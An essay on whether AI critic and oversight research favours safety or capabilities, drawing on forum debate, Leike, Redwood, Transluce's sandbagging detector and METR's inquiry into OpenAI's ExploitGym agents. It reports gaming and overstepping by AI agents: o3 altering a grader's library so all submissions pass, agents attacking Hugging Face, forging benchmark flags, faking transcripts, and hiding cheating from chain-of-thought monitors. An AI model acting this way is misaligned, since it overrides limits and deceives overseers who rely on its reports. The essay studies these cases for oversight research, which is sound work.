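The 2023 forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* questions whether safety researchers should want better supervision of very hard tasks. It takes the common example of an "AI CEO", a system that runs a company and makes decisions people can't properly evaluate, and argues that nobody should be trying to build one. It says researchers should instead make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge with conventional tools, and seek broad agreement against anything more ambitious. If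 that is the goal, methods for supervising an AI CEO look mostly like capabilities research, because they make it possible to train one.

The author was wary of the argument that somebody else will do the work if safety researchers don't. That may be true for a while and then stop being true, because what researchers choose to work on influences what others consider acceptable. When this happens may also vary between kinds of research. An estimate of d_G that treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed would leave out this effect.

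In a later addition, the author said that a bigger problem than acceleration is that the safety argument for AI assistance is partly circular. It says that a system is safe because people checked it with an assistant that was itself safe. Somebody has to establish that the first assistant is safe, and the author didn't think anyone had. The author did see a use for assistance on tasks that people can already judge. A developer could have people assess a system both with and without AI help, and deploy it only if they judged it safe both times.

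One commenter argued that safety researchers should stay out of this area because others will do the work anyway. Once models are competent enough to make superhuman supervision tractable, the commenter expected capabilities researchers to have strong incentives to work on it, and thought it would be unreasonable for profit-seeking companies to neglect it. In the commenter's view, safety researchers who did this work earlier would speed up AI progress and neglect safer topics. The commenter made an exception for supervision tied to human values, such as superhuman judgment of people's wellbeing, because companies might not develop it on their own.

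Other people use the same premise to argue that critics do no harm. The commenter concluded that work on general supervision has little benefit, and the inequality above is consistent with both conclusions. If companies will eventually do the work, the case for doing it now depends on what overseers gain in the meantime.

Another commenter disagreed with the post's focus, arguing that anyone who dislikes AI doing tasks that people can't evaluate should worry most about developers building ever larger models. If models keep getting smarter and people can train them only on external results, developers will produce systems that are very good at predicting and manipulating whatever gets measured. Refusing to train them to act would not be much safer, since anybody could later fine-tune one of these models and cause a catastrophe. The commenter would rather have a norm against building systems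 capable enough to take over.

This commenter thought the danger depends on whether an AI is smart enough to be a CEO, not on whether anyone employs it as one. A system that capable is dangerous in any job if it has hidden aims, and people facing it would want trustworthy AI that could do complicated work to help them. The post's author answered that the two norms don't conflict, since a world concerned enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other. The author also thought training methods mattered more than the commenter allowed, because without reinforcement learning or similar training, developers might not get agents (systems that pursue goals through a series of actions) for a long time.

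A third participant doubted this, because anyone with a model that only answers questions can turn it into an agent without further training. A short program can prompt the model for the best next action towards a goal, carry out the action, report the result and prompt it again. The author accepted that somebody would build such agents, but counted building them deliberately among the practices to avoid.

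Developers have since moved a long way towards agents, and they routinely train models with reinforcement learning, so withholding better critics would not restore the situation the author wanted to preserve. The commenter's case is also weakened by treating the size of models as independent of how well developers can train them. If critics make large models more profitable, the profits may help pay for still larger ones.

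### A better model or a smaller one

Safety researchers also disagree about why better reward signals are worth having. Some hope they will prevent models from learning to cheat or deceive. Others think developers would notice most such failures in early, less dangerous models, so the main benefit of a better reward signal is a more useful model.

A critic that makes a model more useful could still reduce risk. Suppose a developer needs an AI that can find security flaws at a certain level. Training with a good critic lets a smaller model reach that level, while a poor reward signal would require a very large one. Smaller models may be less able to plan a deception without revealing it, so the smaller model would be safer at equal usefulness. The commenter who worried about model size also called making better use of a fixed-size model a plausible way to reduce the risk of deceptive AI.

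The benefit depends on what the developer keeps fixed. With a critic, the developer can get the same usefulness from a smaller model, or keep the same computing budget and get a more capable model that is no smaller.

InstructGPT showed that, by the measure Leike cites, a developer could use human feedback to train a model that people liked as much as one over 100 times larger. Companies instead used human feedback on larger models. They would need a reason to treat critics differently, such as a cap on model size or a safety rule that makes larger models more expensive to deploy.

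### Leike's answers about acceleration

Leike's plan is for AI to do most alignment research while people evaluate it. One objection is that automating alignment research is too similar to automating AI research in general. Everyday alignment work is mostly writing code, training models and looking at results, so an AI that automated it could also speed up capabilities just when safety research needed more time.

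His first answer is that automated machine-learning research "will happen anyway", because he finds it very hard to believe that researchers won't think of it as soon as it becomes feasible. This is plausible, but if a safety team's critics brought such automation forward by a year, everyone else working on safety would have a year less to work before it arrived.

Leike also argues that automation would make it easier to move resources to safety. Alignment research is limited mainly by a shortage of talented people, and a company can't quickly get more experienced researchers by using more computer chips. Once AI can do the research, the company can move chips from capabilities to alignment whenever its safety methods are inadequate. Leike expects this to be easier than asking colleagues to stop work they are excited about. Developers of very capable AI also have an incentive to make it do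 what they want, so he expects them to put resources into alignment if doing so is easy.

The same flexibility lets a company move chips away from alignment. Suppose a company gives 10% of its chips to safety. Automation lets it raise that share to 40% in a month, or cut it to 2% just as quickly if a competitor releases a better model. Leike gives a reason to expect an increase, but he argues from incentives, not from what companies have done. The incentive is also to make AI obey its developer, which doesn't address every risk to other people.

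He suggests focusing on tasks that help alignment more than capabilities. Alignment researchers are still working out their field's basic concepts, so AI that helps them find the right questions could be especially valuable. Better priorities might make the existing work much more effective even if nobody automated the engineering. But this is also the work he would least want to entrust to a model whose alignment is in doubt, and people would find it hard to check.

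Leike considers one more reply, that computing power drives AI progress more than research does. In the past trends he cites, the computing power used in AI doubled about every 3.4 months, while algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Over 16 months, computing power would grow about 26-fold and efficiency only twofold. Safety research that happened to improve algorithms would add to the smaller factor. Leike doesn't put much weight on this reply, because the trend may not continue and somebody may discover a much better design.

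A reader of the essay objected that even if AI helps with alignment, alignment work may lag behind capabilities, and people may no longer be able to control a system once it is powerful enough. None of the answers above fully addresses this problem. Shifting compute to alignment helps only if the company does so before a system becomes that powerful and waits for the results.

### Speeding up only the abilities that safety needs

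Greenblatt and Stastny defend a more selective kind of acceleration in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They consider a situation in which people eventually have to let AI systems do nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including aligning the next generation and making strategic decisions. They would rather hand this work to systems only slightly above the minimum ability it requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims).

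AI might become dangerous in other ways before it is good at safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want AI to gain the skills that safety work needs sooner, such as researching confusing conceptual questions and judging well where feedback is poor, so that it can automate safety research earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. They accept that this may speed up AI progress somewhat in general. They are much less keen on making AI more useful for all kinds of work, since success would clearly speed up AI progress.

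Companies will solve part of the problem for commercial reasons, because many profitable tasks are fairly hard to check. But they may instead train heavily on easily checked tasks and hope that the skills transfer. Redwood Research sees little short-term commercial reward for good judgement in areas where mistakes take a long time to show up. It also sees little for research that makes scheming less likely without making products better, since a scheming model can look at least as good to customers as an honest one.

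Companies will quickly build a critic that finds bugs, because customers notice bugs, but they may be slow to build one that finds a hidden assumption in a plan for aligning the next model. The replaceability argument depends on this difference in delays. Greenblatt and Stastny are not certain of the difference, and acknowledge that commercial work on hard-to-check tasks might produce methods that also help a great deal with safety.

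The case against selective acceleration starts from the overlap between alignment and capabilities research. AI that can't reason well about messy questions without a known answer is bad at both alignment research and deciding which capabilities experiments to run, so a method that fixes the first problem may fix the second. For example, researchers found that asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers. The technique worked across many kinds of task and helped lead to models trained to reason at length, though at first it looked like a harmless way to get more out of an existing model. A technique for improving AI's philosophical reasoning could spread in the same way.

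Some safety work also needs time more than labour. Suppose an international agreement on AI would take eight years to negotiate and verify, because each step depends on the one before, and dangerous AI is nine years away. A new critic saves alignment researchers 500 person-years of work but brings dangerous AI forward by two years, so the agreement comes a year too late. These numbers are also invented, but they show why the outcome can be worse even when a critic helps alignment research more than capabilities research.

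AI that is good at alignment research is also useful only if people can trust it to do that research honestly, and models still flatter users and break their developers' rules. Opponents of selective acceleration expect models to gain the missing research skills as they improve in general, so they would work directly on making models trustworthy.

They also point to a tension in the defence that safety researchers are too few to affect the frontier. It is hard to believe all at once that a skill is neglected enough for a small team to improve it, that it is useful for capabilities research, and that companies have already found every easy improvement. Anyone who accepts the first two claims should expect the team's discovery to help companies too. The defence is stronger if the skill is narrow, and a clear example of a method that improved only one such skill would be good evidence for it.

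The argument that developers would build the same critics anyway is weakest for critics of hard-to-check work, which matter most for both oversight and capabilities. Companies may be slow to build these critics, so a safety team could give overseers help they would otherwise lack for years. But developers have no answer key or automated test for these tasks, so a new reward signal would also be most useful to them here. Safety researchers' contribution to code critics is easy to replace, so it changes little for either oversight or capabilities.

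### What correlations between benchmarks can establish

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurements. They define safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances. They tested whether more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks, to find out which benchmarks are open to this.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation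 between the rankings. Without ties, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where m is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. It is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the calculation with the amount of computing power used in training, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
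|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |

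Researchers often use GPQA and QuALITY for scalable oversight experiments. Scores on both datasets correlate with general capability more strongly than pairs of capability benchmarks correlate with each other on average (67.5%). Ren and colleagues conclude that these datasets measure little beyond general capability, and that many oversight methods developed on them tend to be repackaged ways of improving capabilities.

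Only the first conclusion follows from the figures. GPQA measures whether a model can answer hard science questions. An oversight experiment uses the same questions to test whether a judge who can't answer them becomes more accurate with a critic's help. More capable models score higher on GPQA, as expected, but their scores don't measure how much the judge improves.

Even a correlation involving the overseer's own performance wouldn't show what effect a critic has. The numbers in the table below are invented. The first in each pair is the share of tasks the generator gets right, and the second is the share of flaws the overseer catches.

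| Model used | Before the critic | If the critic helps only the overseer | If the critic helps only the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40%, 30% | 40%, 50% | 60%, 30% |
| Medium | 60%, 45% | 60%, 65% | 80%, 45% |
| Large | 75%, 60% | 75%, 80% | 95%, 60% |

The larger model does better on both measures in every column, so the correlation is always 100%. But the critic has opposite effects in the last two columns. A researcher can only tell these effects apart by keeping the model fixed and comparing results with and without the critic.

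*Safetywashing* illustrates the same distinction with the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. Across language models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so a better score mostly indicates a more accurate model. Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches reality, when researchers compare two methods on a single model. But they don't want to rely on this, because researchers often stop keeping the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. In image recognition, for instance, researchers proposed robustness measures that adjusted for general ability, but later studies gradually stopped using them.

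The study gives a good reason to be cautious about spending effort on critics. If larger models acquire a safety property anyway, researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain. This is the replaceability argument again, except that the improvement would come from growth in computing power instead of from another company. The argument applies well to a critic's ability to detect errors, which has tended to improve with models' general ability, but less clearly to explaining errors to people. Saunders and colleagues found that the gap between detecting and explaining flaws in summaries did not shrink in larger models.

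### Newer measurements

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question with AI agents. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, is closer to a critic's job than GPQA is. A model reads 571 records of what agents did and classifies each as safe or unsafe. R-Judge scores only this verdict, so the model acts as a discriminator.

Among 20 models, those that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also tended to be better judges. MMLU scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's success on safe and unsafe records. Their correlation with specificity, the share of safe records that the judge correctly called safe, was only 0.16, so more knowledgeable models were not reliably better at avoiding false alarms. The specificity result is tentative, because that correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models.

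R-Judge's official score, F1, also hides false alarms. A judge who calls every record unsafe finds all the dangerous ones, and its F1 score is

$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 52.7%, which gives a score of 0.69. That beat five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer who chose a critic by this score could end up with one that objects to everything.

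The researchers also found that models with similar knowledge scores could differ considerably in safety depending on which company made them. This fits the idea that developers' choices matter as well as general progress, but each company contributed few models and the researchers don't claim to have shown a cause. Their results also show that small samples can mislead. R-Judge specificity had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing or failing harmful tasks across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

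Other safety measures are less closely tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' general rating of a model and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. Finding flaws is an ability, so it is more likely to improve with general capability than good behavior is. Good critics are therefore more likely to arrive without safety researchers' help, but a more capable model isn't necessarily safer overall. GPT-5 would be a far better critic than GPT-2, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that it may count as less safe because it can help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could never produce.

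## Which critics and uses could favour oversight

Some critics are harder than others for a developer to use to improve a product. This depends on what the critic looks for, who controls it, what they do with its verdicts, and whether an automatic test could judge the same work.

### Looking for deception instead of mistakes

A critic that finds lying or rule-breaking might help oversight without improving anyone's programs or proofs, whereas finding bugs helps with work that customers already pay for. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, has a detailed plan for something like this. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes an assistant that would answer questions about another AI system, called the subject model, such as whether it has an aim it would deny if asked, or when it sandbags (deliberately performs below its ability).

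The assistant would turn each question into a short program that a person can run. For sandbagging, the program has four steps:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as "moderately difficult coding tasks".
2. The subject model does each task twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another language model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
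4. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and reports whether the difference is greater than 1.5.

Testing one description this way is easy, but finding descriptions that produce a large difference is harder, and Transluce wants to train the assistant to find them. The program prints its result before the description of the tasks, so a model that learns to predict what comes next learns to start from "the difference was greater than 1.5" and name tasks on which the subject probably sandbags.

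Transluce plans to begin with a large body of such printed results. It would run about 100,000 programs, based on experiments in machine-learning papers, on about 10,000 inputs each, producing a billion examples. It would then use reinforcement learning to teach the assistant to search for rare behaviour, and finally human feedback to teach it to answer questions in ordinary language and explain why its program captures what the person asked. Transluce intends to test the idea first with about 10,000 examples and a model of at most 8 billion parameters.

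In the reinforcement-learning stage, the assistant proposes a range of prompts x and replies y, described by a probability distribution q. When it is looking for a particular behaviour, its reward is the average of

$$\log p_0(x) + \log p_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)$$

The first two terms are higher when the prompt is natural and the subject model is likely to give that reply. The third rewards variety. J is a judge's rating of whether the reply shows the behaviour, and λ sets how much that rating counts. In a hypothetical example from Transluce, the assistant looks for prompts that make a model switch languages spontaneously. Asking the model to answer half in Spanish scores low because the switch isn't spontaneous, while asking what the Portuguese word "saudade" means scores higher.

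A coding model would gain little from learning to catch deception, and there is some evidence that specialised training can develop such skills without a larger general-purpose model. Steinhardt's earlier essay *Oversight Assistants* describes a model based on Llama-8B that researchers trained to explain what makes individual neurons in a language model fire. Its explanations were better than those of GPT-4, which was probably about ten times larger. The researchers scored each explanation by having another language model use it to predict the neuron's activity, and Steinhardt accepts that the explainer was probably exploiting this measure to some extent. Explaining neurons is also very different from catching deception. But if small specialised models can do such work, organisations that don't build frontier AI can do it too.

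Transluce's training data accurately records what each program outputs, which is why Transluce says the data can never be "wrong". But many of the programs rely on a language model's judgement, which can be mistaken. If the judge in the sandbagging program misses subtle sabotage in a reply, the program will record a small difference, and the assistant will learn nothing about the sabotage.

A developer could also use the assistant to train the subject model, although Transluce's plan doesn't include this. The assistant would find tasks on which the subject sandbags, and the developer would reduce the subject's reward whenever the program found a large difference. Suppose the subject averages 8 without the label and 6 with it. The developer wants it to avoid the penalty by scoring 8 both times, but it could also do so by scoring 6 both times or by sabotaging its work in a way the judge doesn't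 notice.

The main objection to relying on the critic's target is that models that cheat less are also better products. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists several ways current models fail users, including overselling incomplete work, downplaying problems and cheating on tasks. Companies have commercial reasons to fix all of these.

Cheating also spoils training. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a system for solving a programming problem. The model found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the library so that every submission would pass. Suppose a developer trains a model with GRPO on four attempts at such a task. One succeeds honestly, one cheats, and two fail. The grader gives the first two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the honest and cheating attempts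 both get an advantage of +1. If a critic detects the cheating and the developer changes that attempt's reward to 0, the honest attempt's advantage rises to +1.73 and the cheating attempt's falls to −0.58, so training teaches the task better.

The case that critics help oversight more than capabilities is stronger for critics that look for concealed abilities or aims. A model that hides its hacking ability during a safety test may seem no worse to customers, and its developer may find it easier to release. Discovering the hidden ability helps whoever decides whether the model is safe, but it doesn't give the developer a better coding assistant.

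### Critics in the hands of outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can keep a critic out of the developer's training runs and has less reason than the developer to overlook bad news. A large investigation in 2026 showed how much AI can help such an evaluator, but also how much the evaluator may still depend on the developer.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of tasks that involve exploiting known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, largely to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reconstructs what happened.

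Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed further agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

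METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so the critics extended what three people could oversee. METR also gives three reasons to doubt the critics' work.

The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand but found the messages hard to understand without a lot of context. They expect that other errors remain.

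METR also found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved, and quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

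METR still worried that the analysts might have lied. It noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the analysts were reviewing their own model's conduct. An outside evaluator that uses the developer's model as a critic is independent as an organisation, but its critic may still share the generator's blind spots.

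Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on an earlier METR collection of transcripts that people had already labelled. At settings that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the cheating and around 80% of the sandbagging. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so models may sandbag differently without such instructions.

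Hall and Thompson conclude that auditors are more useful for estimating how common misconduct is than for finding every case. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates flags 80 of them and 495 innocent ones, so only 14% of the flags are right. But an evaluator who knows the error rates can still work out from the total, 575 flags or 5.75%, how common sandbagging is:

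$$\frac{5.75\% - 5\%}{80\% - 5\%} = 1\%$$

The estimate is accurate only if the error rates are. If the auditor flagged 6% of innocent transcripts but the evaluator assumed 5%, the same calculation would give 2.3%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested its cheating monitor against cases that people had found, and treats the number of attempts the monitor detects as a minimum.

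Outside evaluators also need a developer's cooperation. For METR's investigation, OpenAI provided the transcripts and the models, and switched off safety filters that had been interfering with the analysis. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR says it was aware that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Hall and Thompson's problem was instead that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to audit the transcripts, and the researchers didn't change their prompt to get around this.

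Outsiders' findings also reach the developer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the assessment by METR and Redwood informed the company's own analysis. Some of these findings could improve future training. For example, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. A developer could use this to remove broken tasks from training.

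A published investigation is much less useful for training a generator than a reward signal, because training needs a score for each of many thousands of attempts and an investigation gives the developer only a few findings. If the evaluator keeps the critic and its scores private, the developer can fix the problems the investigation describes but can't repeatedly adjust a model until it scores well with the critic. So an outsider's control of the critic is a better reason than the critic's target to expect that it will help oversight more than capabilities. This reason is weaker if the evaluator lets the developer run the critic as often as it likes.

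### Checking at deployment without training on the check

A developer can also hold back its own critic. OpenAI partly does this with its code reviewer, which it keeps separate from the more sensitive checks that score Codex's code in training. Trębacz and colleagues worry that a generator optimised too strongly to pass a check will pick up cautious or stylised habits that make its code harder to review. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer on reviewing as a separate task.

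The reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. When it leaves a comment, the engineer changes the code 52.7% of the time, and more than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes need bug fixes after engineers merge them.

OpenAI watches for signs that Codex is learning to write code that gets past its own reviewer. The reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex lead to a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for code written by people. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works, while acknowledging that the two sets of code may differ in other ways. But the rates cover only problems that the reviewer mentioned. If Codex had learned to hide a certain kind of bug, the reviewer wouldn't comment on it, and both rates could stay the same.

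Another test used problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems, even with a small fraction of the computing power that Codex had used to write the code. But as the reviewer's computing power decreased, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. This is weak evidence that AI-written code is harder to review, and the test can't reveal problems that both reviewers and people miss.

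OpenAI's reviewer isn't a fully held-out critic, because it is the same underlying model as the generator. In the talk on the system, Trębacz also said that engineers' responses to comments could provide extra training signals. OpenAI could then use each confirmed bug to train the generator, as in the "/safedir" case.

Matt MacDermott gives a simple argument for holding a critic back in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose that a developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, and that each has a 10% chance of working. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trains a model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, the chance that the finished model is aligned will probably stay at about 10%. If the developer instead throws away each model that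 fails and tries another idea, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

This is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer must train between five and six on average to get one. A second test with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the chance to 90%, but the developer would have to train about 11 models on average to get one that passes both.

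One commenter pointed out that the ideas might mostly work or mostly fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one even if every model is misaligned, so the chance of an aligned model is back to 10%. The number of failures is then important evidence, because the developer should need about one attempt if the ideas work and about ten if they don't. A developer who ignores a long run of failures loses most of the information from the test.

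Competition discourages developers from keeping critics out of training. A company that retrains from scratch after a failed test may lose months to a rival that trains on the test's verdict and gets a passing model at once. Safety researchers sometimes want to train on these verdicts too. One commenter on *Oversight Assistants* thought that a subject model would find it harder to deceive an overseer used only for audits, but that oversight methods add less value if nobody can train on them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for training on some measures of good behaviour and keeping others for evaluation, on the grounds that all alignment training already relies on imperfect measures. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also argues that some measures are better used in training and others held in reserve, and that the choice affects how well a developer can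 measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

Even a company that wants to keep a signal out of training may fail. Developers monitor models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they answer or act, to detect misbehaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its reasoning revealed cheating, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it. OpenAI therefore has a policy against scoring this reasoning in training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally did so when training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that monitoring had become less effective, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

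Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward for Claude Mythos and also affected two other models. These accidents show that a rule isn't enough without a system for detecting breaches. OpenAI had only recently built such a system when it found its own breach. Because the breaches were accidental, they don't show that competition makes companies break such rules.

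Agents may also try to evade a critic that nobody has trained them against. The ExploitGym agents expected an AI grader to read their transcripts and check that they had solved each task in the intended way, although OpenAI had not set up such a check, according to METR. The agents extensively researched how to fake or delete parts of their transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained faked records of the commands agents had run. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. Keeping a critic out of training removes one way for a generator to learn the critic's weaknesses, but a capable agent can also read about or guess how a check works, then look for a way around it.

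### Where an automatic test exists, and where it doesn't

The effect of a critic also depends on what a developer could use in its place. For example, a generator might write a program to find the median of a list of numbers by sorting the list and always returning a single item. This is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is halfway between the middle two items. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the program returns 3, but the median is 2.5. If the developer has a thorough set of tests, including lists of both even and odd length, the program fails them.

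A critic's verdict would add almost nothing to the reward here, because the tests already separate right programs from wrong ones more accurately than the critic does. Its explanation could still help an engineer. A failed test shows that the program returned 3 instead of 2.5, and the critic can add that the program has no rule for lists of even length. An engineer would see that anyway in a program this short, but in a large codebase such an explanation could save hours. The generator might also use the explanation to repair its program, although the tests often provide enough information for that.

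To find out whether a new model sabotages safety research, a generator might propose giving it 50 safety tasks and 50 ordinary programming tasks and comparing its scores. The critic might point out that the safety tasks are harder, so an honest model would also do worse on them, and suggest giving the model the same tasks with different stated purposes. A person can follow this objection even if they couldn't design the experiment, but no automatic test can show the developer whether the improved plan is sound.

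Suppose that people working alone approve 90% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones, and that with the critic they approve 85% of sound plans and 45% of flawed ones. A plan earns a reward of 1 if they approve it. The table compares this case with the median program, for which the tests are always accurate. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Median program, without critic | Median program, with critic | Research plan, without critic | Research plan, with critic |
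|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers that people approve | 0% | 0% | 80% | 45% |
| Average extra reward for a sound answer over a flawed one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

For research plans, the critic prevents many bad approvals and makes the reward four times better at distinguishing sound plans from flawed ones. The generator could learn from this reward to design fairer experiments, including ones that compare ways of making AI more capable.

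Researchers at Meta have already built rewards for tasks without a good automatic test. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* replaces the ordinary reward model or fixed test with a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. This method gave large gains on mathematics and physics problems that are hard to check automatically.

Some tests seem reliable until a generator learns to cheat them. In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving data called a flag. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right one without breaking into anything. A critic that read the transcript could distinguish a forged flag from a captured one, which is impossible from the flag alone. The overseer would learn that the agent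 had cheated, and a developer who used the critic in training would stop rewarding forgeries. As generators get better at exploiting tests, critics may become more valuable for both oversight and capabilities, even where developers now rely on tests alone.

### How the features combine

No real critic has every feature that favours oversight. The table compares four, including DeepSeek's proof verifier.

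| Critic | What it looks for | Who controls it | What people use its verdicts for | Can a test settle the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's proof verifier | Flaws in proofs | The developer | Training and selection | No, unless someone writes a formal proof |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | Bugs | The developer | Review before engineers merge code | Often, by running the code |
| METR's AI analysts | Misconduct and attempts to hide it | An outside evaluator using the developer's model | A published investigation | Sometimes, by tracing an action in the records |
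| Transluce's planned assistant | Deception, sandbagging and other unwanted behaviour | An outside organisation | Answering people's questions about a model | Partly, by running a program that may rely on an AI judge |

A critic that looks for deception can lose its advantage for oversight, depending on how it is used. If OpenAI took METR's analysts and rewarded agents whenever the analysts reported no misconduct, the agents could earn that reward by behaving well or by hiding their misconduct better. METR could then infer less from a report of no misconduct, even though the analysts would still be looking for deception. Moving OpenAI's reviewer to an outside organisation would make less difference, because OpenAI could still train Codex on software tests and its own critics.

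A critic model would have the best chance of helping oversight more than capabilities if an outside evaluator owned it, used it to check for concealed misconduct, and kept its scores private. METR came close to this arrangement but had to borrow the model. Transluce's plan could supply a specialised model, but a developer would still have to give the evaluator access to the system it wants to check.
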